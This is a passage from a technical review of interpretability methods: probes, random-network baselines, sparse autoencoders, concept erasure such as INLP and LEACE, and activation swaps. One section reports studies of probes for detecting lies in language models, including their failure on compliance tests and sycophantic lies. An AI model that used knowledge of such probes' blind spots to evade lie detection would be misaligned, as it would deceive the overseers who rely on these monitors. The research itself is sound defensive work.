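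| Network | Forward $R^2$ | Reverse $R^2$ | Spectral concentration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with weight decay | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Trained without weight decay | 1.00 | 0.78 | Close to 1 |
| Random weights | About 1 | About 0.2 | 0.71 |

The random network's forward $R^2$ was already close to 1 at a width of about 100. Weight decay probably helps because it penalizes the large weights needed to read a variable from a direction with little variance. Spectral concentration distinguished trained from random networks less well as they grew, with the random network's score rising from 0.16 with 4 units to 0.71 with 1,024. Wide random networks also came close to trained ones when tested on values of the variables outside the training range. Reverse predictivity was the only one of the three measures that still separated them clearly at the largest width.

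### Results on trained vision models

To test real models, Kutluozen and colleagues drew 10,000 scenes in each of two styles, one underwater and one in a Western setting. Each scene contained four people and two animals, whose positions gave 12 variables. These are the averages over both styles for DINOv3-B/16, a vision transformer trained without labels:

| | Pretrained | Random weights |
|---|---|---|
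| Forward $R^2$ | 0.91 | 0.66 |
| Reverse $R^2$ | 0.19 | 0.02 |
| Reverse $R^2$ as a share of its ceiling | 0.31 | 0.04 |
| Spectral concentration | 0.26 | 0.03 |
| Correlation between predicted and true positions in the other style | 0.46 | 0.10 |

The pretrained model is far from random on every measure, but it is also far from a linear world model of these positions. Five other pretrained transformers gave similar reverse scores. Larger DINOv3 models had a higher forward $R^2$ but a lower reverse $R^2$, so the positions could be decoded better but accounted for a smaller share of the activity.

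Kutluozen and colleagues consider transfer between styles their strongest evidence that pretraining produces shared directions. With activations averaged over image patches, the correlation was 0.91 within a style and 0.65 across styles for the pretrained model, compared with 0.51 and 0.23 for the random one. The gap between the models was about the same in both cases, which they take to mean that pretraining's contribution doesn't depend on style. But the pretrained model's probe lost much of its accuracy across styles, so the two styles only partly share the directions for position. For CLIP, a model trained on images with captions, the random network transferred almost as well as the pretrained one (0.31 compared with 0.34).

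The paper describes its diagnostics as necessary conditions only. Low scores rule out a linear world model of the chosen variables, but high scores do not establish that a network has learned one. The clearest example is 3D Shapes, a dataset of single objects against plain backgrounds, where the raw pixels had a reverse $R^2$ of 0.84 because simple properties such as colour account for most of the differences between the images. A random DINOv3 scored 0.67 and the pretrained one only 0.11. A network may also score low despite encoding a variable faithfully, if it does so along a curve that linear measures miss.

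The comparison between pretrained and random networks also depends on the choice of variables. Changing how the researchers coded the variables reversed the result in two of the six pairings of three standard datasets with two models. On photographs of celebrities, where the variables were 40 yes-or-no attributes, pretrained networks reached 28% to 36% of the ceiling and random networks reached 7% to 11%.

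### Which diagnostics depend on the scaling of the axes

Rotating the activity doesn't change reverse predictivity or spectral concentration, so neither measure can show that individual neurons are special. Stretching the axes can change both. In the ten-neuron example, multiplying the two informative neurons' activity by 10 raises the reverse $R^2$ from 0.11 to 0.93 and spectral concentration from 0 to 1, while the forward $R^2$ remains 1.

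Real activations show the same dependence. Standardising each unit of DINOv3 barely changed its reverse $R^2$ (0.181 before and 0.175 after), but rescaling all 768 principal components to equal variance lowered it to 0.009, compared with 0.006 for the random network. That rescaling is an invertible linear map, so it removed no information, but it removed most of the difference between the two networks. A high reverse $R^2$ therefore reflects how information is arranged in the network's own coordinates, where a variable with more variance is easier to read through added noise.

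Transfer depends less on scaling. As with CCGP, stretching the axes does not affect least squares with enough data, but it can affect the ridge probes used here. A fixed ridge penalty also distorted the forward comparison at first. It constrained the probes on random DINOv3 features much more, because those features had 14 to 29 times less variance than the pretrained ones. Choosing the penalty separately for each network by cross-validation raised the random network's forward $R^2$ from 0.33 to 0.66.

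### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

Random networks can also mislead researchers who look for features without first choosing a variable. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared the original models with copies whose weights were random but had the same mean and variance as the trained weights.

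To score a feature, a language model described the text that activated it, then used the description to judge whether highlighted words in other passages activated the feature. In many settings, features from random networks scored about as well as those from trained ones, though the gap was wider in the smallest models. Scores fell to near chance only in a control that gave each word a new random vector every time it appeared. A consistent vector for each word therefore seems to be enough for many features to look interpretable.

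Part of the reason may be that language is already sparse, since any passage involves only a few of the possible words and topics. Suppose the input is $x=Dz$, where most entries of $z$ are zero. A random matrix $W$ maps $x$ to $Wx=(WD)z$, which still depends on the same few nonzero entries. An autoencoder could recover that structure even though the network had learned nothing. In toy experiments by Heap and colleagues, random nonlinear layers sometimes made their inputs look even sparser, but the experiments don't settle which effect matters more in transformers.

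Commenters in a LessWrong discussion, *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, accepted the result but attributed it to the scoring method. Many features of random networks respond to a single token, and "activates on this token" is the easiest kind of description to verify. One commenter quoted a control from Anthropic's 2023 work on a one-layer model. The model's random version also had many single-token features, but the researchers couldn't make much sense of its other features.

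Heap and colleagues found a similar difference in how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens. Features became less tied to single tokens in later layers of trained models, but not of random models. Their result means that a high average score is weak evidence of learned features unless a random network scores clearly lower, though they do not claim that autoencoders fail to find learned features.

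### Truth probes on unfamiliar inputs

A probe that decodes a variable better from a trained network than from an untrained one may still be relying on something else the trained network learned that correlates with the variable. Researchers can check by testing the same network and probe on inputs where the correlation disappears or reverses.

This can matter a lot in lie detection. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026), language models played characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. The dataset contains 8,916 responses from three models. A response counts as a lie if it contradicts what the model says in its ordinary role as an assistant. By that definition, a probe that tracks the character's beliefs fails, even though it may be measuring something real.

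In the first version of the test, true answers always followed the ordinary assistant prompt and false ones the character prompt. A probe could therefore succeed by recognising the prompt. The second version placed both kinds of answer after the character prompt. These are the AUCs for some of the probes on Llama 3.3 70B, where a score below 0.5 means that the probe tends to rank false answers as more truthful:

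| What the probe learned from | Different prompts | Same prompt | Compliance test |
|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements in a chat | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.11 |
| Instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.17 |
| Replies to "Did you lie?" | 0.90 | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| True and false replies in the same context | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.03 |
| The new probe by von Klinski and colleagues | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

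The compliance test checks whether a probe detects truth or just compliance with instructions. For instance, a user asks for 7 + 6 in square brackets, and the probe has to score "(13)", which is correct but in the wrong format, above "[11]", which is wrong but in the right format. All the probes in the table except the new one did much worse than chance. In their training data, the true answers had usually been the ones that followed instructions, so the probes could have learned to detect compliance.

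The new probe's training data included questions where the prompt required the wrong answer, which broke this correlation. Its perfect score on the compliance test is therefore to be expected, as von Klinski and colleagues acknowledge. Its success with the characters is better evidence, because it was not trained on them. Other confounds probably remain. On Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe was nearly perfect on the compliance test and two similar tests, but scored only 0.17 when both answers followed the character prompt.

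A network may have a general code for truth even if a probe fails on new inputs. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, trained probes on five kinds of statement, such as empirical facts, logical inferences and facts about fictional worlds. The probes generalised well across these kinds but were close to chance on sycophantic lies, where a model abandons its original answer to agree with the user. A probe trained on all the datasets together did well on every one. A narrow probe's training data may not determine which of many directions will generalise, as with the rewarded trials in the earlier CCGP example.

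Ying and colleagues could predict transfer almost perfectly from a measure of similarity between two probes' weights, $w_1$ and $w_2$:

$$\frac{w_1^\top\Sigma w_2}{\sqrt{w_1^\top\Sigma w_1}\sqrt{w_2^\top\Sigma w_2}}$$

Here $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the test activations, so the measure equals the correlation between the two probes' outputs. The measure explained 98% of the variance in transfer scores, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine between the weights. Unlike the cosine, it stays the same under every invertible linear map, because the changes in the weights and the covariance cancel.

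The joint probe could have succeeded without a shared code. In the earlier one-hot population, a decoder trained on all four conditions decoded the context perfectly, although no neuron fired in more than one condition. A joint truth probe could similarly add up separate directions for separate kinds of lie. A stronger test would be to try the probe on a kind of lie that was missing from its training data.

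## Deleting decoded information to test whether a network uses it

Even a probe that worked on every kind of lie would not show whether the network's behaviour depends on the information the probe decodes. Researchers can test this by deleting that information and measuring how much worse the network performs. The hard part is deleting all of it without damaging anything else.

### What observation can rule out

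In *Causal interpretation rules for encoding and decoding models in neuroimaging*, Weichwald, Meyer and colleagues (2015) worked out which causal conclusions brain recordings support without an intervention. They distinguish decoding models, which predict an experimental condition from brain activity, from encoding models, which predict activity from the condition. They also treat stimuli and responses separately.

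When the experimenter chooses the stimuli at random, any feature of brain activity that varies with the stimulus must be an effect of it. Experimenters can't randomise a person's responses in the same way, so activity that precedes and predicts a movement might cause it, or some unmeasured process might drive both. They can conclude only that a feature unrelated to the response does not cause it, provided that separate causal effects don't cancel out.

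Whether a feature contributes to a decoder doesn't establish whether a stimulus affects that feature or whether the feature helps cause a response. In the first cats-and-dogs example, neuron B improves decoding although the animal has no effect on neuron B. Conversely, suppose that region X drives region Y, which drives a hand movement. X's activity adds nothing to a decoder that already has Y's activity, even though X helps cause the movement.

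Comparing encoding and decoding models can show that a stimulus affects a feature only indirectly. This is the case if the feature varies with the stimulus but adds nothing to a decoder that already has all the other features. Weichwald and colleagues applied this rule to EEG recordings from 18 people who were resting or planning to reach for a target. They concluded that the instruction to plan affected higher areas, such as the precuneus, only through other brain activity.

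### Information that a task does not need

Researchers can control an artificial network's training data, which allows a more direct demonstration. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Some networks saw only past-tense sentences, so tense could not help them choose an answer. Others trained on the same number of ordinary examples.

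Probes decoded tense about equally well from networks trained on the past tense alone and networks trained ordinarily. In one type of recurrent network, accuracy was 82.8% after past-tense training and 82.9% after ordinary training, where chance is 50%. The results were similar when all the training sentences had singular subjects or singular objects.

Much of this information came from the pretrained word vectors that the networks started with. When networks of the same type started from random word vectors, a probe's accuracy for tense fell from 82% to 61%. In a further experiment without real words, the task was to determine whether two strings began with the same letter, and Ravichander and colleagues inserted the letter "c" into half of the strings at random. Probes could detect the "c" well above chance. The probes were less accurate on networks with fewer hidden units, although these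 networks performed the task just as well. A network with spare capacity may therefore keep information that its task doesn't require.

### Deleting one direction

The simplest deletion removes the probe's own direction from the activity. If $w$ is the probe's weight vector, scaled to length 1, each activation vector $h$ becomes

$$h' = h-(h\cdot w)\,w$$

Since $w\cdot w=1$, the probe's weighted sum $w\cdot h'$ is zero for every input. The researcher replaces $h$ with $h'$, runs the rest of the network and records the drop in accuracy.

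This projection moves each activation vector at right angles to the probe's boundary, so it depends on lengths and angles, which rotations preserve. Rotating the activity, deleting the probe's direction in the rotated space and then rotating back gives the same result as deleting it without rotating. Other invertible linear maps can change the result.

The earlier example with the variables $a$ and $b$ shows how. When the two neurons carry $a$ and $b$, the weights for $a$ are (1, 0), and deleting that direction leaves (0, $b$), which contains no information about $a$. When they carry $a+b$ and $b$, the weights are proportional to (1, −1), and deleting that direction leaves both neurons carrying $b+a/2$. A new decoder can then get $a$ right in three of the four combinations by checking whether either neuron's activity exceeds 1.

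The deletion fails here because the weights for $a$ point in a different direction from its activity pattern, (1, 0).

### Removing every linear trace

Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, deal with what is left by repeating the deletion. They developed their method, *iterative nullspace projection* (INLP), mainly to remove information such as gender from word vectors:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the variable.
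2. Delete the directions that the classifier uses.
3. Train a new classifier on the remaining activity, and repeat until none does better than always guessing the most common label.

In the population that carries $a+b$ and $b$, the second round deletes the direction (1, 1), and no activity remains. INLP has therefore removed $b$ as well as $a$.

A more precise method, *least-squares concept erasure*, equalises the average activity of the classes. *LEACE* (2023) proves that this is exactly what linear erasure requires. With the usual ways of scoring errors, such as squared error, a linear decoder's average loss is at least as high as if every activation vector were replaced by the average for its class. If those averages are all the same, no decoder can beat a constant guess. Many linear operations would equalise the averages, and LEACE chooses the one with the smallest mean squared change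 to the activity. For a variable with two classes, its formula reduces to

$$h' = h-\big(w\cdot(h-\mu)\big)\,p$$

Here $\mu$ is the average activation vector, $w$ is the weight vector of a least-squares decoder, and $p$ is the corresponding activity pattern, calculated with the earlier formula from Haufe and colleagues. LEACE uses the weights to measure how much of the variable is present, then subtracts that amount along the pattern.

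An invertible map $A$ leaves the decoder's output unchanged and turns $p$ into $Ap$, so it turns $h'$ into $Ah'$. LEACE thus deletes the same information in every basis:

| | Neurons carry $a$ and $b$ | Neurons carry $a+b$ and $b$ | Rotated by 45° |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activity after deleting the decoder's direction | $(0,\ b)$ | $(b+a/2,\ b+a/2)$ | $(-b/\sqrt2,\ b/\sqrt2)$ |
| Accuracy of a new decoder for $a$ | 50% | 75% | 50% |
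| Activity after LEACE | $(0,\ b)$ | $(b,\ b)$ | $(-b/\sqrt2,\ b/\sqrt2)$ |
| Accuracy of a new decoder for $a$ | 50% | 50% | 50% |

This makes LEACE suitable for testing whether a network uses a variable, but its results can't show that any axes are special.

A simpler alternative, *mean projection*, uses an orthogonal projection to remove the activity's component along the direction between the class averages. In the middle column it would leave (0, $b$). This also erases $a$, but the mean squared change in the activity is twice as large as with LEACE. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) found that a single mean projection removed gender from word vectors about as well as 35 rounds of INLP, and disturbed the similarities between other words less.

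### Amnesic probing

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested which grammatical properties BERT relies on to predict words. They used INLP to delete each property from the final layer and measured how often BERT still predicted the right word. For comparison, they deleted the same number of random directions. They also tried to restore the lost information by supplying the true labels and retraining the output layer. If accuracy recovers, the loss of that property is enough to explain the drop.

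BERT was right 94% of the time before any deletion. Deleting information about broad parts of speech, such as noun and verb, lowered this to 62%, while deleting random directions lowered it only to 90%. Supplying the part-of-speech labels restored accuracy fully. When BERT had to fill in hidden words, the deletion mostly affected words with a grammatical function. Accuracy on determiners such as "the" fell from 82% to 17%, but accuracy on nouns fell only from 43% to 34%. In some sentences, BERT replaced "and" with "rotate" and "of" with "say".

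A probe also predicted with 85% accuracy whether a word began a phrase, compared with 59% for always guessing the more common answer. But deleting this information did not make BERT's predictions worse. Across the six properties tested, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the effect of deletion, although six properties are too few to rule out a moderate correlation. BERT may also have used phrase boundaries in earlier layers, since deleting them from middle layers in the fill-in version made its predictions somewhat worse.

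The results for dependency labels, which describe a word's grammatical role, are harder to interpret. INLP deleted 738 directions from activation vectors with only 768 entries. Accuracy fell to 7%, but deleting random directions also lowered it to 12%. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated the experiment with more precise methods:

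| BERT's accuracy after deletion | Dependency labels | Detailed parts of speech | Broad parts of speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| INLP | 8.7% | 14.6% | 73.0% |
| As many random directions as INLP | 4.7% | 4.9% | 90.2% |
| Mean projection | 79.5% | 65.4% | 86.9% |
| LEACE | 86.8% | 71.0% | 90.2% |
| As many random directions as LEACE | 93.7% | 94.0% | 94.0% |

For the first two properties, random deletions did more harm than INLP, so the INLP results are not evidence that BERT uses either property. LEACE provides that evidence, because it lowered accuracy much more than deleting random directions did, but the effects are far smaller than those measured with INLP. Their size still depends on the method. For dependency labels, mean projection lowered accuracy about twice as much as LEACE did, even though both removed about the same number of directions.

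### Refitting the probe

Many researchers delete only one direction and treat the change in accuracy as a test of whether the network needs the variable. *Refit the Probe* trains a new probe on the altered activity to check whether the deletion removed the variable.

The study used three tasks in which a network reads a sequence and updates an answer at each step:

- **Parity:** whether the number of 1s so far is odd or even.
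- **Permutations:** the combined result of successive rearrangements of three items.
- **Brackets:** how many brackets are currently open.

It trained five kinds of four-layer network on each task: a transformer, two versions of Mamba (which updates a running state instead of using attention), and two older recurrent designs. Four random starts for each combination of network and task gave 60 networks.

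Deleting the probe's direction hardly changed the accuracy of new probes, which stayed within 0.02 of the original in all but two of the 60 networks. For brackets in the transformer's first layer, accuracy was 1.000 before and after the deletion. For parity in Mamba's last layer, it was 0.987 before and 0.988 after.

The paper illustrates this with a network that stores a variable $y$ twice, as $h=(y,y)$. Suppose the probe reads only the first copy. Deleting its direction leaves $(0,y)$, and a new probe can still read $y$ perfectly from the second copy. If later layers also read the first copy, the network fails even though $y$ is still available. If they read the second, the network's output stays the same, even if it cannot do the task without $y$. Neither result shows whether the network needs $y$. Deleting the direction of a probe that weighted both copies equally would have removed $y$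 entirely, so the result can depend on which of several equally accurate probes the researcher fits.

The experiments produced both patterns. On the bracket task, deleting one direction reduced the transformer's accuracy above chance by nearly a third, although new probes did as well as before. On the parity and permutation tasks, the reduction was never more than 4.9%.

The study then used INLP to delete up to 100 of each layer's 128 directions. In nine of the ten combinations of architecture and task (parity or permutations), this removed 78% to 98% of the accuracy above chance. Deleting random subspaces of the same size removed at most 4%. The small effects of deleting one direction had therefore been misleading.

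These large drops are less informative about how the networks compute their answers, because the deleted variable was the network's required answer. Most deletions were in the last layer, where little more than the output map remained, and removing the answer there should almost always ruin performance. The result is still a good check on the method, since deleting only one direction failed to detect a dependence that had to exist.

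The bracket task is more informative in this respect because the deletions took place in earlier layers. But deleting 100 random directions from the transformer's first layer reduced its accuracy above chance by 59%, so it is fairer to compare deletions of fewer directions. Deleting 32 directions found by INLP reduced it by 83%, compared with 4% for 32 random directions.

The study also fine-tuned two pretrained language models, Pythia-160M and Mamba-130M, and deleted up to 256 of 768 directions:

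| Task and model | New probe's accuracy after deletion | Relative loss of task accuracy | Loss with random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parity, Pythia | 0.54 | 0.71 | 0.02 |
| Parity, Mamba | 0.64 | 0.89 | 0.01 |
| Brackets, Pythia | 0.42 | 0.92 | 0.42 |
| Brackets, Mamba | 0.49 | 0.71 | 0.10 |

(Relative loss is the share of accuracy above chance that the model lost. A probe's chance accuracy is 0.50 for parity and 0.09 for brackets.)

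For parity in Mamba, deleting only the probe's direction removed 0.02% of the accuracy above chance. The activity varied no more along that direction than along a random one, so deleting it barely changed the activity.

Most of the larger deletions were still incomplete, with only 4 of the 16 fine-tuned models reaching chance before the limit of 256 directions. The paper therefore treats the losses as lower bounds on the effect of complete erasure. But the losses could also overstate that effect, because INLP may have removed other useful information along with the target variable. The random subspaces may not control for this, since they matched INLP's deletions in number of directions but not necessarily in how much activity they removed.

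### Where deletion hurts most

The layer where a probe works best would seem the natural place to look for a variable's use. In the bracket task, however, deleting the probe's direction did the most damage several layers earlier:

| Model | Layer with the best probe | Relative loss there | Layer with the greatest loss | Relative loss there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 12th of 12 | 19% | 8th | 30% |
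| Pythia-410M | 23rd of 24 | 4% | 10th | 21% |
| Mamba-130M | 24th of 24 | 0.7% | 20th | 46% |

This comparison deleted a single direction, so it measures how fragile each layer is, not where the network needs the variable. The largest losses also varied between training runs, with standard deviations of about 20 percentage points. Which layer has the best probe means little when several are nearly tied, as in Pythia-160M, where probes were close to perfect from the seventh layer on. The mismatch between the best probe and the largest loss is clearest for Mamba, whose last layer had the best probe but lost almost nothing from the deletion.

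A more precise deletion in BERT shows a similar mismatch, though in the other direction. *LEACE* reports that erasing part-of-speech information did the most harm in layer 11, while linear probes decoded it best in earlier layers. INLP had its greatest effect in layer 6, but it removed 360 dimensions there, compared with 17 for LEACE, so its peak may partly reflect the loss of other information.

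### Interpreting a drop, or no drop

A deletion needs two controls. Refitting the decoder shows whether the variable is gone, and deleting random subspaces of the same size shows how much harm any deletion of that size would do. Together they allow four results:

| | Accuracy drops more than with random subspaces | Accuracy drops no more than with random subspaces |
|---|---|---|
| A new decoder still recovers the variable | The network is sensitive to the deleted directions, but may not need the variable | The network may be using what remains |
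| No new linear decoder beats chance | The network relies on something in the deleted subspace, possibly the variable | The network can do the task without a linear code for the variable at that layer |

Even after complete linear erasure, a drop in performance has several possible explanations. For example, the network may have relied on something that merely correlates with the deleted variable. If ripe apples are usually red, deleting ripeness also removes some information about colour. Supplying the true labels again is only a partial check, because the retrained layers may learn to use them in a new way.

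Deletion can also produce activity that never occurs in normal use. Suppose one neuron carries $a$ and another carries $b$, each either 1 or −1. Two ReLU units in the next layer receive $a$ and $-a$, so their outputs always sum to 1. An output unit adds this sum to $b$ and fires if the total exceeds 1.5, which happens exactly when $b=1$, regardless of $a$. But deleting $a$ sets the first neuron to zero, so the sum becomes zero and the output unit never fires. A random-subspace control might not reveal the problem, because deleting a random direction would usually leave some of the first neuron's activity in place.

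*LEACE* erased information about parts of speech from every layer of several language models. In the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, prediction loss rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text, while random deletions had no effect. In the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia, the loss rose from 0.64 to 3.57. Predicting each token from its overall frequency, ignoring context, would give a loss of 2.66. A model that had lost only its information about parts of speech should do at least that well, so the deletion probably disrupted other computations too.

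If the network's accuracy doesn't drop after the deletion, the variable may survive in a nonlinear form. After 35 rounds of INLP on word vectors, Ravfogel and colleagues found that linear classifiers could no longer predict whether a word was associated with men or women (49% accuracy, down from 100%), but a small neural network still could with 85% accuracy. In one four-layer Mamba network from *Refit the Probe*, deleting 23 directions reduced a new parity probe's accuracy to 51%, yet the network performed as well as before. Since the network's task was to output parity, the information must have survived in a form the probe missed.

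*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that even a linear score can retain class information after the class averages become equal. Suppose a neuron's activity is −2 on a third of cat trials and 1 on the rest, with the signs reversed for dogs. Both averages are zero, so logistic regression gives the neuron no weight. But guessing "cat" whenever the activity is positive is right two-thirds of the time.

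Later layers may also rebuild what a deletion removed. When Elazar and colleagues deleted information about broad parts of speech from any one of BERT's first seven layers, probes on later layers lost only about 6 to 13 percentage points of accuracy. Other components can also compensate, which *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls the "hydra effect". Erasing the variable from every layer prevents linear recovery, but each additional deletion may disrupt something else.

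Ravichander and colleagues argue that if a network stays accurate after a property is deleted, it does not need that property, but that a drop in accuracy is weak evidence that the property matters. The first claim holds only if no trace of the property remains, including in nonlinear codes and other layers. If a precise erasure lowers accuracy much more than deleting random subspaces does, that is stronger evidence of use than any decoder can provide, but the experimenter still has to rule out that the erasure lowered accuracy by making the activity abnormal. An interchange intervention can reduce that risk by replacing the decoded part of the activity with its value for another input instead of deleting it.

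## Swapping decoded information between inputs to test whether a network uses it

In an *interchange intervention*, the researcher runs the network on a *base* input, replaces part of its activity with the corresponding activity from a *source* input, and lets the later layers run as usual. If that part carries the decoded variable and the network uses it, the output should change as if only that variable had changed. Researchers who study language models usually call this method activation patching.

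### One worked swap

In a task from psychology, a participant sees two pairs of objects and judges whether the same relation holds in both. Two identical circles and two identical stars count as a match. So do a circle with a square and a star with a moon, because the objects differ in both pairs. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) use this task in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* to explain what it means for a network to follow an algorithm. The obvious algorithm has two intermediate variables, $a$ and $b$. The variable $a$ is 1 if the objects in the first pair are identical and −1 if they aren't, and $b$ is defined the same way for the second pair. The answer is "yes" when $a$ and $b$ are equal.

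Suppose a network solves the task and carries these variables in the rotated form used earlier, with one neuron for $(a-b)/\sqrt2$ and another for $(a+b)/\sqrt2$. A test of whether it uses $a$ could go as follows:

1. The base input has two identical pairs, so $a=b=1$. The activity is $h_b=(0,\ 1.41)$ and the answer is "yes".
2. The source input has two non-identical pairs, so $a=b=-1$. The activity is $h_s=(0,\ -1.41)$ and the answer is again "yes".
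3. The direction for $a$ is $v=(0.71,\ 0.71)$. The researcher replaces only the component along $v$:

$$h'=h_b+\big(v\cdot(h_s-h_b)\big)\,v=(0,\ 1.41)-2\,(0.71,\ 0.71)=(-1.41,\ 0)$$

4. The later layers run on $h'$.

In the algorithm, changing $a$ to −1 while $b$ stays at 1 gives "no". The network also outputs "no", because $(-1.41,\ 0)$ is the activity it normally has when $a=-1$ and $b=1$. Both original inputs give "yes", so the swap cannot have produced "no" by copying the source's answer. Swapping a single neuron would not have changed $a$ alone, because the first neuron is at zero for both inputs and swapping the second changes $a$ and $b$ together.

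### Causal abstraction and distributed alignment search

The theory behind this test is called *causal abstraction*. An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if interventions on the algorithm's variables have the same effects as the corresponding interventions on the network. An *alignment map* defines this correspondence by reversibly transforming a layer's activity into new coordinates and assigning a separate group of coordinates to each variable. Researchers can't test every possible intervention, so they usually test swaps between real inputs and report *interchange-intervention accuracy*, the share of swaps for which the network's output matches the algorithm's output under the same swap.

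In the worked example, the direction for $a$ was known in advance. *Distributed alignment search* (DAS), described in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025), learns the direction instead. The researcher chooses how many dimensions each variable gets and starts from an arbitrary orthogonal map (a rotation or reflection). DAS then carries out many swaps, compares the network's output with the algorithm's answer, and adjusts the map by gradient descent to reduce the difference. The network's weights stay fixed. Unlike a decoder, which is trained to predict the variable, the map is trained on how swaps change the output.

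DAS finds a subspace but no preferred basis within it, as Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, point out. If the columns of $P$ are perpendicular axes of length 1 for the subspace, the swap is

$$h'=h_b+PP^\top(h_s-h_b)$$

Rotating the axes within the subspace by $R$ turns $P$ into $PR$, but $(PR)(PR)^\top=PP^\top$, so the swap stays the same. A successful swap of a plane therefore gives no evidence about the axes inside it.

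Comparing DAS with swaps of whole neurons is more informative about the neuron basis. Geiger, one of the developers of DAS, and colleagues could not find the same-or-different algorithm in a trained network by assigning sets of neurons to the variables, but they found it after rotating the layer. Sutter and colleagues also found that neuron swaps generally did worst. This suggests that no separate groups of neurons carried the two variables in those networks. However, a rotation has far more adjustable numbers than a list of neurons, and the greedy search for neurons may have missed the best set.

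Restricting the map to rotations makes DAS depend on how the axes are scaled. In the earlier population whose neurons carry $a+b$ and $b$, the decoder weights and activity pattern for $a$ point in different directions. A swap along one direction uses that direction both to measure the difference between inputs and to change the activity, so it cannot always produce the activity that normally goes with the new combination of $a$ and $b$.

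### Accurate decoders that fail the swap test

A cheaper option is to skip DAS and swap along the direction of an ordinary decoder. Emneby and colleagues show why this can fail badly when the decoder has no penalty on its weights. They write the activity in terms of its principal components, which are uncorrelated, so the decoder's weight on each component has a simple formula:

$$w=\frac{\operatorname{cov}}{\sigma^2+\lambda/n}$$

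Here cov is the component's covariance with the target variable, $\sigma^2$ is the component's variance, $n$ is the number of examples and $\lambda$ is the ridge penalty, which is zero for least squares.

Even if a component with standard deviation $\sigma$ is unrelated to the target, their covariance in a sample of $n$ examples is rarely exactly zero. Its typical size is $\sigma\sigma_f/\sqrt n$, where $\sigma_f$ is the target's standard deviation. Dividing by $\sigma^2$ gives a least-squares weight of about $\sigma_f/(\sigma\sqrt n)$, which grows without limit as $\sigma$ approaches zero. With 8,000 examples and $\sigma_f=1$, an unrelated component with a standard deviation of 1 gets a weight of about 0.011, while one with a standard deviation of 0.001 gets about 11. A ridge penalty of 10,000 reduces these weights to about 0.005 and 0.000009.

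The huge weights barely worsen the predictions, because they multiply tiny activities, but they dominate the decoder's direction. Two inputs hardly differ along such a direction, so swapping along it barely changes the activity.

Emneby and colleagues tested this on two models. The first was a small transformer trained to predict symbols from a random process with three hidden states. An ideal predictor tracks the probability of each state, and the correct output for any set of probabilities is known exactly. The researchers shifted the activity to change the decoded probabilities and compared the output with the correct one. The second model was Llama-2-7B, which completed "was born in 19" for 8,000 people. They swapped the activity along one direction between people and compared the model's expected decade after the swap with the source person's decade. The average squared difference is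 the *intervention loss*.

| | Decoding error | Intervention loss | Angle to DAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toy transformer, least squares | 0.0001 | 0.214 | 89.8° |
| Toy transformer, ridge | 0.0040 | 0.0020 | 28.9° |
| Toy transformer, DAS | 0.0032 | 0.0019 | – |
| Llama-2-7B, least squares | 0.07 | 13.7 | 84.7° |
| Llama-2-7B, ridge | 0.25 | 7.1 | 26.3° |
| Llama-2-7B, DAS | 0.69 | 6.4 | – |

The least-squares decoders fitted the data best but had almost no effect on the output. Llama's loss without any intervention is 13.7. In the toy transformer, a single component with a variance of about $10^{-18}$ accounted for 91.5% of the decoder's squared weight.

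Testing a decoder on new data does not always expose the problem. It did in Llama, where the least-squares error rose from 0.05 on the training people to 0.38 on others, while the ridge error barely changed. In the toy transformer, the least-squares decoder was still about ten times as accurate as the ridge decoder on new sequences, even though swaps made with it had no effect. The covariance in the toy transformer's quiet directions was therefore not just sampling noise. Emneby and colleagues leave its origin open.

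Llama's best ridge direction put little weight on the largest principal component, which had about 6,700 times the variance of that direction, so ridge did not succeed simply by favouring whatever varies most. As the penalty $\lambda$ grows, the weights become proportional to each component's covariance with the target. These covariances form the activity pattern that Haufe and colleagues recommend interpreting instead of the weights, so raising the penalty gradually moves the decoder's direction from the unpenalised weights to the pattern. In Llama the most effective direction lay between the two.

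Emneby and colleagues therefore advise choosing the penalty by intervention loss instead of decoding accuracy. Their evidence comes from two models, and they picked the penalty on the same data they used to report the result. This reuse is a minor worry because they chose among only about a dozen decoders, each fitted without information about interventions. A larger limitation is that the best ridge direction in Llama removed only about half the loss. DAS did little better, so a single direction at that layer seems to give only partial control over the decade.

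### Dormant pathways

A swap can also succeed for the wrong reason. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows this with a linear network that copies its input $x$ to its output through three hidden neurons. The hidden activity is $(x,\ 0,\ x)$, and the output is twice the second neuron's activity plus the third's. The first neuron carries the input but has no effect on the output, so it is *disconnected*. The second can affect the output but is always zero, so it is *dormant*. Only the third passes the input to the output.

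Take a base input of 1 and a source input of 3. Swapping the third neuron changes the output from 1 to 3, as it should. But swapping along the direction halfway between the first two neurons turns (1, 0, 1) into (2, 1, 1), which also gives an output of 2 × 1 + 1 = 3, even though the third neuron keeps its old value. This swap copies part of the difference between the inputs from the disconnected neuron into the dormant one, a route the network never uses.

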